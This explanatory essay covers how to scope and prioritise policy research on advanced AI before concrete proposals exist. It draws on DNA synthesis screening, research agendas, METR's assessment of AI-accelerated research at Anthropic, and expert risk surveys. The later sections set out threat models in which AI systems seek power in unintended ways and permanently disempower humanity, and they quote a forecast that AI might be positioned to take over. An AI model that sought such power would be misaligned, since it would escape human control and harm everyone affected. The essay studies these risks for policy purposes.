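# How to scope and prioritise policy research on advanced AI before proposals exist

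## What policy research does before there are proposals

Policy research is the study of what governments, companies and other organisations could do about a public problem, and what would happen if they did. Most of it deals with measures that have already been written down, such as a bill or a draft standard, and examines what they would cost, whom they would affect and whether they would work. Research on advanced AI, meaning AI systems substantially more capable than those in use at the time, has often had to start before there were any such measures. For years, the people who worried about these systems had no bill to assess and did not agree on what the danger was.

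A *proposal* is a measure specific enough for a named body to adopt, such as a draft law, a standard or a company rule. *Pre-proposal research* is policy research people do before such measures exist, to establish what the problem is and what anyone could do about it.

"AI may help people make pathogens" is a problem. It names a harm and a suspected cause, but a legislature can't vote on it. "Screen DNA orders" is an option for addressing it. Companies sell synthetic DNA made to order, and an attacker might need to buy some, so a check at the point of sale might stop the purchase. The option leaves nearly everything else open, including who must screen, which orders, against what list, and what happens to a firm that refuses. A proposal, such as a draft statute, has to settle at least some of these questions. One example is S. 3741, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. According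 to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, it would direct the US Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen both their orders and their customers.

People easily underestimate the work needed to turn a policy option into a workable rule. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a White House policy of 5 November 2026. Suppliers to federally funded life scientists must screen every order of 50 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA) or more, use software that a federal standards agency has verified, and keep records for at least eight years. Someone had to work out why the threshold should be 50. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a 78-letter piece of the smallpox genome under an invented company name. *The evolution of the United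 States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) explains that firms reportedly did not screen pieces under 100 letters at the time, because short sequences set off too many false alarms.

### Three kinds of work

Matthijs Maas (2023), in *Advanced AI Governance*, sorted the field's literature into three lines of work that match these steps fairly well.

Problem-clarifying research investigates what Maas calls strategic parameters, the features of the world that determine what sort of challenge AI poses. Technical parameters include how soon very capable systems might arrive, by what route, and how they could cause a catastrophe. Others concern who is likely to build these systems, with what chips and staff, and what existing law covers. Maas also includes historical research in this category, such as studies of the failed Baruch Plan for international control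 of nuclear weapons.

Option-identifying work maps who could act and with what tools. Maas calls the tools "levers" and the ways outsiders can get an actor to use them "pathways". In the DNA case, the Commerce Department is an actor and compulsory screening is a lever. A pathway would be the June 2026 open letter, reported in The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others, asked Congress to require screening by law.

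Prescriptive work chooses priorities and drafts measures. It produces a "policy product", which Maas defines as "specific legible proposals that can be presented to key actors". Pre-proposal research therefore includes the work on problems and options, as well as the first part of prescriptive work, which is deciding which problems deserve a draft. In compiling his review, Maas found more organised literature on the problem than on concrete proposals. He also guessed that he had captured at best about 70% of the research on many questions, because much of the field's work is never made public.

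It makes sense to do these things in order because whether an option is worthwhile depends on what the problem is. DNA screening helps if attackers need to buy DNA, and Epstein and colleagues note that some biosecurity professionals doubt how much this matters, because there are many other ways to obtain a pathogen and buying short strands is only the start of a complicated process. Someone who thinks laboratory skill is the main barrier will care more about what users can learn from AI models. Anyone who writes a proposal before this disagreement is settled has to assume that one side is right.

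A poor choice of terms can cause problems later, because laws fix the wording. Maas's companion report, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), uses the term "governance misspecification" for rules whose wording turns out to be a poor stand-in for their purpose. US export controls in the 1990s defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers kept getting faster, and officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically orbiting them.

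In practice people rarely keep to the order. DNA screening is again a fair example, and the history that Epstein and colleagues trace is close to backwards in places:

- In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook, New York, reported that they had made live poliovirus from sequence data and commercially available DNA fragments. The problem was now in plain view.
- In June 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church circulated a proposal to screen all orders, license equipment and reagents, and set up a clearinghouse for suspicious requests.
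- In December 2004 Congress made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime, with a minimum of 25 years in prison.
- In October 2007 researchers from the J. Craig Venter Institute and two other institutions published a set of policy options for synthetic DNA. They made no recommendations.
- In 2010 the government issued guidance, which was voluntary.

The statute came almost three years before that study of the options, and it had the kind of flaw Maas describes. The law covered any virus with at least 85% of the smallpox virus's gene sequence. That arguably included vaccinia, the virus in the smallpox vaccine, and DNA companies feared that a routine order could make them party to a serious felony. By December 2006 the government's biosecurity advisory board was recommending repeal.

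Congress had some reason not to wait. The law followed the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters, and legislatures act under the pressure of events. People also learn from drafting. The question of how similar to smallpox a virus must be to count as smallpox seems academic until someone has to write a number into a criminal statute. Waiting also has a drawback, known as the Collingridge dilemma: early in a technology's life nobody understands its effects well enough to write good rules, and by the time they do, the technology is hard to change.

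In this case, the policy option is about twenty years older than the AI version of the problem. When the signatories of the 2026 letter argued that AI could weaken the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach, they already had a tested remedy, which saved a great deal of time. Having one ready also carries a risk, since people may favour a measure because it is available when the new problem calls for something else.

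### Four terms

*Advanced AI* means AI that is substantially more capable than current systems, regardless of design, so a system that researchers in 2015 would have called advanced may be an ordinary product in 2026. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for roughly this idea, including "artificial general intelligence" and "frontier AI".

*Transformative AI* is defined by its effects. Luke Muehlhauser (2020), in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, defined it as software with at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution had. Such software doesn't have to think like a person. Muehlhauser's example is a handful of narrow systems that automate parts of American and Russian nuclear command and, in the worst case, start a war by mistake. The drawback, as *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* points out, is that people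 may be able to recognise such an impact only afterwards. Researchers can accept this limitation, but regulators can't, because they have to decide which models a rule covers.

*AI governance* means the norms, laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use AI. It includes a developer's internal rule about when to stop training a model as well as government policy. Muehlhauser separates governance research, the work of learning what good governance would be, from governance practice, the work of trying to get companies and governments to adopt it.

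An *intermediate goal* is more specific than a broad aim but less specific than a particular measure. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, by the think tank Rethink Priorities, gives the global health example "improve literacy rates in Sub-Saharan Africa", which is more specific than making people better off and less specific than any one school programme. In AI, "give governments more insight into AI training" is an intermediate goal, and a reporting rule with a form and a deadline would be a measure that serves it. Much pre-proposal research consists of choosing among such goals, which is hard partly because reaching some of them might do harm.

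### From a few institutes to a crowded field

In 2015 the field consisted of a few small institutes, according to *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early survey by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The two established ones, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, each ran on about $1 million a year. Then Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million to pass on to researchers. About 300 applicants asked for nearly $100 million, so money was scarcer than people willing to do the work. There was little to propose, however, and Open Philanthropy thought it was too early to advocate regulation. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen recall that the funder saw few obvious interventions, so it paid for academic research, new institutions and training.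 Dedicated centres followed from about 2018, notably the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Muehlhauser still listed as a main bottleneck that funders could not tell which intermediate goals were worth pursuing, or even which would do more good than harm.

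Two surveys from either side of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 show how fast the conversation changed. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities asked 229 people with knowledge of the field how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible intermediate goals, and 107 replied. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports that, by May 2023, 51 of 92 experts had responded to a list of 50 statements about what companies building human-level AI should do. The question had moved from which goals to pursue to which practices particular firms should adopt. Both samples are small and drawn from similar groups of specialists, so they are not evidence of what policymakers thought. But Maas's review, published the same year, already catalogued many proposals for pauses in development, licences for developers, controls on chips and other inputs, new national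 regulators and international treaties. A few ideas of these kinds have since become law.

### Early for some problems, late for others

Different issues leave the pre-proposal stage at different times, so it did not end for all of them in 2023.

In late 2026, the question of whether to screen DNA synthesis orders is close to settled. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe support from both American parties and from industry, and they discuss late-stage difficulties such as gridlock in Congress and rules that fail to keep up with the technology. The White House policy doesn't cover buyers without federal money. Two bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, are before Congress, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants legislators to merge them and cover every supplier. More research on whether screening is a good idea would add little.

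AI that speeds up AI research is much further from concrete proposals than DNA screening is. Berger and Oehlsen mention early modelling which suggests that automated software engineering could feed back into AI development and accelerate it dramatically. It is still unclear what harm would follow, by what steps, and who could slow the process down, and there is very little that a legislature or regulator could adopt now. A researcher who went straight to drafting, as suits DNA screening, would be guessing at the answers to these questions.

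Research can also return to questions about the problem after proposals exist. The Nuclear Threat Initiative asks for tests of screening software against AI-designed sequences. The software compares orders with known dangerous sequences, and an AI-designed sequence might do the same damage without resembling any of them. How often that could happen is a question about the problem, but it has come up during an argument about statutory text.

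When an issue is new, funders and officials most often want early research to establish the size of the risk and the amount of policy work needed. The size of the risk includes how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how it compares with other harms they could address instead. Open Philanthropy ended its 2015 survey by asking whether deliberate misuse of AI or loss of control over an AI agent was the larger danger. The amount of policy work includes how many people would have to work on what, and for how long, before a usable measure exists. Researchers can't infer one from the other. A very large risk may need little new policy if an existing agency has the powers to deal with it, and a narrow measure can take a very long time. Church circulated his screening proposal in June 2004, and twenty-two years later federal rules still do not require a company to screen an order from a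 privately funded lab.

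## Dividing a vague problem into answerable questions

Before researchers can estimate the size of a risk, or the policy work it calls for, they have to say which risk they mean and what they want to know about it. This step proved so hard for advanced AI that people came to treat it as its own type of research.

### Disentanglement research

In September 2017 Carrick Flynn, then project manager of the AI strategy programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the name *disentanglement research* for work that separates and defines the questions in a field whose concepts and methods are not yet settled. He admitted that the name was "squishy" and made up.

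The researcher Ben Garfinkel gave the example of asking which paths of AI development are plausible and how their policy implications differ. AI might improve piece by piece, as industrial machinery did, or it might jump from roughly its 2017 level to outperforming people at nearly everything. Garfinkel wanted a list of scenarios good enough to support statements such as "policy X would help in scenarios A and B but not in C". Nobody had such a list, and even writers who had argued about this for years, such as Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, still had trouble explaining to each other what they were picturing.

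Flynn thought this gap was holding up all the other work. Whether a government should found a national AI laboratory, or make developers strictly liable for accidents, depends on how AI will develop and who will be competing with whom. Those questions also depend on each other, and until someone separates them, economists, lawyers and China specialists have no defined question to work on. Without their results there is no strategy to tell campaigners what to campaign for.

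Flynn also thought guessing was dangerous, because early moves are hard to undo. A legislature rarely passes the exact opposite of a law it has just passed, and an arms race is easier to start than to stop. He could name only three recommendations to governments that he thought were robust: fund safety research, commit to a principle of the common good, and avoid arms races. He added joint research projects between governments as a tentative fourth. He concluded that most people who wanted to help should build careers in positions of influence and wait.

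That was a lot to ask, since hardly anyone could do the work they would be waiting for. Flynn said he had tried it and failed. The only way he knew to identify people with the talent was by their past success, and his best advice to a beginner was to read around, find a topic and "do magic". He has since labelled the piece as no longer endorsed, without specifying in the label which parts he rejects.

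One of his readers, who knew the medical establishment, objected at the time that AI strategy depends on governments, companies and academic communities, and that people learn how such organisations work by dealing with them. If ten clever outsiders divided medicine into tidy hypotheses, the reader argued, someone with years in the field could dismiss the result in minutes. This seems right about roughly half of the subject. A former official knows things about whether a ministry could run a licensing scheme that carefully defining the question won't reveal. But in 2017 nobody had years of experience with AI that does AI research.

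Other readers said some decisions could not be delayed. One thought the chance to influence certain policies might last only one to five years, and doubted that the bottleneck would ever clear. People can't foresee every flaw in a policy, so they might do better to start, watch what happens and correct it, learning from early mistakes while the consequences are still small. Another reader, with contacts in Washington, expected policymakers to act whatever the specialists did. If the specialists held back, policy would be worse and other people would gain the influence.

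The disagreement is over how many early mistakes are reversible, and the reader who praised them conceded that people may not know this in advance. The 2004 smallpox law partly supports both sides, because drafting it raised a useful question and Congress then wrote a bad answer into criminal law.

Flynn's diagnosis remained relevant even after he stopped endorsing it. Four years later, Muehlhauser still listed a lack of clarity about goals among the field's main bottlenecks. Flynn's recommendation has held up less well because policymakers did not wait.

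### Four divisions of the same problem

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 research priorities list three policy questions in order: which policies to study, what criteria to judge them by, and which are best. Analysts work this way on mature problems. The second step is valuable because it can show why people disagree. One person may judge a licence for AI developers by whether anyone could enforce it, and another by whether it would slow useful research. But the sequence needs policies to start from, and in 2015 there were hardly any. It doesn't help a researcher find out what the danger is or who could act on it.

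Three years later, *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) divided the field by subject. The "technical landscape" covers what AI could do, how fast it is improving and how hard it is to make safe. "AI politics" covers how firms, governments and publics will behave, including whether they will race each other. "Ideal governance" covers the values and institutions people would choose if they could. An earlier draft compared the field to building a city, which needs someone who knows the price and strength of steel, someone to deal with developers and residents who want different things, and someone to draw a master plan. The draft also had a fourth cluster, on crafting policies, which the 2018 version omits.

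Dafoe's division helps political scientists and engineers see where their skills fit, and it makes room for questions that have no policy attached yet. It is a poor guide to what to do first, as Dafoe himself says. He deliberately didn't recommend priorities for the field, and he warned readers that the agenda could feel like a "firehose". Dividing by subject also spreads any single policy problem across the agenda. Dafoe opens with a laboratory that expects, within 6 to 24 months, to build systems with superhuman abilities in several strategic fields, potentially including AI research. A researcher who wanted to know what to do about superhuman AI research would have to combine his passages on rapid progress, measurement, races and third-party verification.

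Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, start from what governments might do. They work in the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they sort about 400 questions under four scenarios, with a further group of questions that matter in all of them:

- In *Off Switch and Halt*, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them.
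- In the *US National Project*, the American government races to build advanced AI and to control it worldwide.
- *Light-Touch* resembles the present, with private companies and little regulation.
- Under *Threat of Sabotage*, countries hold each other back by threatening to wreck rival projects.

This is close to what Garfinkel had asked for, except that the scenarios are political rather than technical. It also makes clear, as the other divisions don't, that the right answer to a question can change with the scenario. An American national project, for example, would want security at AI laboratories to be as tight as possible, to keep its lead. Under *Threat of Sabotage*, security has to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and interfere with it. A researcher who asks how secure laboratories should be without specifying the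 scenario will get an answer that is wrong in some scenarios.

The agenda's weakness is that Barnett and Scher have already chosen among the scenarios and devote most of their questions to the halt. They think the default course probably ends in catastrophe, quite possibly extinction. They rate the halt as low risk for loss of control of AI, misuse and war, and rate each of the other scenarios as high risk for at least one of these. Someone who rates the risks differently will find many of the 400 questions irrelevant. Barnett and Scher partly anticipate this, arguing that the ability to monitor and restrict AI would also help against terrorism and geopolitical instability.

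An agenda from 2026 is much narrower. In October, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published the questions about AI accelerating AI research that it believes the public must understand to judge the risk of losing control of AI. A month later METR used them to organise the conclusions of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), beginning with how fast capabilities are improving. Because METR follows one mechanism, its questions concern things that someone could measure, and it is soon clear who holds the data. The questions help to judge a risk, but they don't cover what a government should do about it or what other risks it should worry about instead.

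The four mostly serve different purposes. Dafoe's is good for finding what one has forgotten, and the scenarios are good for testing whether a recommendation depends on an unstated assumption. METR's is the only one a small team could finish.

### What makes a question workable

Barnett and Scher admit that many of their questions are still a step or two short of well-scoped research projects. Their list is useful for seeing which steps are missing.

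Some decision should depend on the answer to a research question. "What are the trends in the cost of AI inference?" (inference means running a model after its training) is clear enough, but even an accurate answer might change nothing unless someone has a choice to make based on it. Someone drafting a law that limits only training, for example, needs to know how fast running costs are falling. If they are falling fast, developers may get much better results from existing models by running them for longer, and the law will achieve less.

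Each question should also be answerable with evidence that researchers can get. Barnett and Scher ask how an American national project might turn advanced AI into a decisive advantage over other countries, but the answer depends on machines that nobody has built. They also ask how private firms have developed national security technology in the past, which researchers can study using archives and interviews with living witnesses.

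People who don't share all of the author's views should be able to work on a research question. Barnett and Scher ask how chip controls could help governments keep up a long moratorium on dangerous AI, but only people who can imagine wanting a moratorium will work on that question. An opponent of any moratorium could work on how large a training run a country could hide from an inspector who had its chip purchase records, and might do it better because they would have a motive to look for ways to evade inspection.

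METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, shows how much work it takes to turn a vague word, "acceleration", into an answerable question. METR used a measure called effective compute, which expresses the progress from an older model to a newer one as how many times more computation developers would have needed to match the newer model with the older algorithms. It then asked forecasters whether effective compute would grow by more in some two-year period before 2029 than it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

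Fitting six years of growth into two triples the pace, so progress that used to take a year takes four months. Because growth compounds, this cubes the annual growth factor. If effective compute had grown fourfold a year, for example, it would have grown by a factor of 4⁶, or 4,096, in six years. Achieving the same growth in two years would require a 64-fold increase each year.

People who expect explosive progress and people who think the idea absurd can both answer that question with a probability. Evidence for an answer is harder to get, since companies don't publish most of the information needed to calculate effective compute. The answer also won't inform any decision until somebody says what they would do if the pace of progress tripled.

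Applying these requirements too strictly would exclude important questions. There is no dataset for Dafoe's questions about what a good future with AI would look like, but a field that dropped them would learn very little about what people want, even if it learned a great deal about growth rates. The requirements are best used on questions that someone hopes to answer soon, and deciding which questions can wait is a separate matter.

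### A worked example: AI that speeds up AI research

The question "Should governments do anything about AI that speeds up AI research?" is too vague to answer usefully. "Anything" covers both a reporting form and a worldwide ban, and sceptics and believers will answer from their general outlook. But the worry behind the question is clear. METR argues that if AI systems greatly accelerate the development of further AI, extreme and risky capabilities could emerge suddenly, before anybody has prepared for them.

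The question divides fairly naturally into four groups:

- On the facts: are developers improving their models faster than before, how much of that is due to AI, and will it continue?
- On visibility: who can observe this, and could a government?
- On levers: what could anyone change that would slow the process or make it safer?
- On timing: by when would a measure have to be in force, and what should set it off?

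The factual questions are the furthest along, mainly because of METR's assessment. METR staff worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation and staff numbers, and the company's own analyses.

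They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main published support is a benchmark index on which Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes the method is right. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR also warns that the index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, and that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would make recent growth look faster by comparison. The estimate could also be too low, since some growth rates have risen further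 recently. The evidence suggests that growth is faster than before, probably by a lot, but an exact doubling is only a rough central guess.

It is harder to say how much of this AI caused. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI, perhaps 80%, but stresses how uncertain that share is. In informal polls on the company's chat system, some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because faster employees do not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

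METR had already raised a related complaint in the spring, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey was little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. It also found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI substantially accelerating research before fully automating it. Dividing the problem carefully is supposed to prevent this sort of mistake. "Can AI replace our researchers?" and "Is AI making our research much faster?" are separate questions, though they sound similar, and by October they had different answers. Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people, with fully autonomous contributions still playing a small part.

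The least settled factual question is whether the acceleration will continue. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computation or data would stop progress in the next twelve months, but said that its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail and that it was not confident in its conclusion.

### What the redactions leave open

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. This affects each group of questions differently.

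On visibility, the assessment shows that outsiders can closely examine what happens inside a leading developer, but they did so by invitation and on the company's terms. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to fit the redacted evidence together. Readers can't resolve that uncertainty by checking the calculations.

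Anthropic had serious reasons for the redactions. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster. If he is right about the second point, full publication would worsen the problem that METR was investigating. Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued the opposite in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She said that because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, outsiders have to develop a standard before they can audit a company against it, and they can't do that if they have to rely on private judgement.

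Both can be right if the evidence can be shared with some people without being made public. A government agency with secure premises could read it without revealing it to competitors. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI), backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report. A subpoena would at least need no new law.

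Officials who relied on public information would have been misled about both how capable AI models were and how fast they were improving. The models a company has released look less impressive than the ones it is using. Mowshowitz notes that, with public models alone, one could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change in the rate of progress, but that this argument fails once unreleased models are included. Tests of public models also have limits. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

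Companies' own summaries are not enough. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it would have misled most readers.

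The redactions do most harm to the question of levers, because what a government should regulate depends on what is causing the speed-up, which Anthropic withheld. In a comment on the US government's AI Action Plan, METR had suggested measuring how far leading developers have automated their research. It also wanted the government to prepare rules that might be needed later, such as compulsory reporting of training runs above a certain scale. A rule based on scale would still cover Anthropic's largest models, but it would not reveal the acceleration if METR is right that training computation isn't behind it. A rule against fully autonomous AI research would also miss most of the present effect, since the gains come mainly from AI assistance. These results are useful for ruling out some levers, but they don't identify a good one.

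Individual companies can slow their own AI development. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training in 2026 to improve safety. Whether anyone can slow all the companies together is a separate question. In an open letter that Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, staff of leading AI companies wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of frontier AI progress, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

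METR's report led many forecasters to revise their timelines. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects these revisions, including a prediction by the researcher Paul Christiano that AI systems might be in a position to take over within six to twelve months. Many others are sceptical. A government can't wait for forecasters and sceptics to agree, and it may not need to, because it can replace the question "when will this happen?" with "what would we have to observe before we acted, and how soon would we learn of it?"

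The second half of that question has a partial, discouraging answer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review was published on 5 November, nearly four months later. If progress were twice as fast, that delay would cover more than seven months of progress at the old rate. It took this long even though the company cooperated and the evaluators were inside the building for most of that time.

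Researchers could replace the original question with this one: what is the smallest set of internal figures that would let an official tell, within a month, whether a developer's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 or of 3? The contents of any reporting rule depend on the answer. People who think the danger is overblown could work on it too, since they would also want a short reporting form. The evidence exists, but for now only Anthropic's staff and the METR team that spent eleven weeks there have seen enough of it to attempt an answer.

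## Estimating the size of the risks

A well-defined question can still concern a harm too small to justify a law. For policy, the harm's likelihood and severity matter, as do who would bear it and how much of it a measure could remove.

People often conflate likelihood and severity. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 1,345 AI researchers how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For the spread of false information, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern, compared with 73% for AI that lets dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. As Grace and colleagues point out, a respondent may worry about a scenario because it would be disastrous or because it is likely, and the answers don't show which. The higher figure for false information therefore doesn't mean researchers think it would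 do more damage than an engineered virus.

Who will pay to prevent a harm depends largely on who bears it. A company whose model gives bad tax advice loses customers, so it has its own reasons to fix the problem. But if the model helped somebody start an epidemic, nearly all of the harm would fall on people who had never bought anything from the company. Berger and Oehlsen say they focus on worst-case risks partly because firms have comparatively weak commercial incentives to invest in safety.

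Researchers can easily forget to estimate the share of the harm that a measure could remove, because it depends on the measure as well as the danger. If no measure can reduce a risk, whether its probability is 1% or 30% makes no difference to policy. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wrote that he had long considered AI risk important and neglected, but that his biggest reservation was whether anyone could do useful work on it so early.

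### Misuse, accidents and structural risks

Karnofsky used "misuse" for cases where somebody deliberately does harm with a powerful AI system or with a technology it helped to create. In an "accident", the system does harm that nobody wanted, for example because its programmers specified a different goal from the one they had in mind, or because conditions changed without the system detecting it. He called the remaining dangers "other risks", such as automation that worsens inequality. Many researchers now call these *structural risks*, in which the widespread use of AI changes an economy or a military balance for the worse even though every system works as intended and nobody means harm.

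Each type of risk requires different evidence. Someone estimating misuse needs to know how many people want to do the harm and what stops them now. For accidents, they need to know how systems behave in unusual conditions and whether developers can catch problems beforehand. Structural risks depend largely on how institutions respond to change, which historians and economists may understand better than engineers do. The remedies also differ, since screening DNA orders may stop a terrorist but has no effect on unemployment.

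Karnofsky gave structural risks a lower priority because he expected them to develop gradually, do less extreme damage and be somewhat less neglected. These reasons make sense for job losses but fit less well with a danger that Open Philanthropy had described a year earlier. If one country expects another to automate its military strategy, that expectation could destabilise nuclear deterrence. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of Anthropic, had suggested that this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI. The dangers that most concern Berger and Oehlsen now include military and information systems that change too fast for the international community to react.

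Adding up separate estimates of the three types of risk can overstate the total, because the types overlap. Karnofsky warned that institutions racing to deploy powerful AI might take too few precautions. An accident during such a race would have a structural cause, so it could be counted under both types.

### Surveys of AI researchers

One way to estimate a probability is to ask people who know the technology. In October 2023 Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which led the survey, the researchers tried to keep people already worried about AI from dominating the sample by mentioning only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation and paying participants $50.

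Each respondent answered one of three questions, assigned at random. The first was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second was how likely people's inability to control AI was to cause the same outcome, and the third was the first question limited to the next 100 years. The median answers were 5%, 10% and 5%, respectively. Depending on the question, 41% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

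These answers are inconsistent. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median answer was higher for the narrower question. Different people answered each question, but they were assigned at random, so the two groups should have had similar views. A likely explanation is that describing how a disaster would happen makes it easier to imagine.

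The mean answer to the first question was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. An official who multiplies probability by harm will therefore get an estimate of expected harm more than three times as large by using the mean instead of the median, and nothing in the survey shows which is right.

The wording of a question can have much larger effects than this. In a separate study that Grace and colleagues cite, researchers asked college graduates about extinction from AI in two ways. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than the others' by a factor of almost a million. AI Impacts doubts that AI researchers are so easily swayed. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole percentage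 would put 0 or 1, and seems unlikely to put 5. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had probably met other unlikely risks, gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. These are good reasons to expect a smaller effect among experts, but even a gap a thousand times smaller could change the conclusion.

The 5% median probably doesn't come from worried people being more likely to take part, which critics have also suspected. AI Impacts found the same median among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), however, found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. That could mean that knowledge makes people worry, or that worried people read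 about the subject.

Selection can produce striking numbers elsewhere. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a public event at Harvard University gave a mean of 50.5% on nearly the same question before the event began. Selection may not account for the whole difference, because the organisers had changed the wording slightly and offered ranges instead of a free choice of number, and AI had advanced for more than two years. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers put the question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. The models' answers are poor independent evidence because the models learned from human writing, which includes a great deal of argument about this question.

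A more basic difficulty is that it is unclear which outcome the respondents had in mind. The question behind the 5% figure covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and AI Impacts acknowledges that extinction may account for only a small share of the 5%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* notes that the headlines after the results were first released all reported some version of a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. A government would prepare differently for extinction than for disempowerment. For example, stockpiling vaccines might save people from an engineered plague, but it would not keep them in control of their institutions.

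### Multiplying the steps of an argument

Most survey figures come without reasons. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith tried to supply them in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He broke an argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that all the earlier steps had come true. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, lists his figures for the first four:

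1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks which confer power, such as science or military strategy, and that can plan with an understanding of their situation (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
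4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause great damage, say more than $1 trillion (65%).

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), the fifth step is that the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity. The sixth is that this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Multiplying the first four figures gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.135, or about a 14% chance of the trillion-dollar damage. Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5%, which implies a probability of roughly 37% for the last two steps together. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

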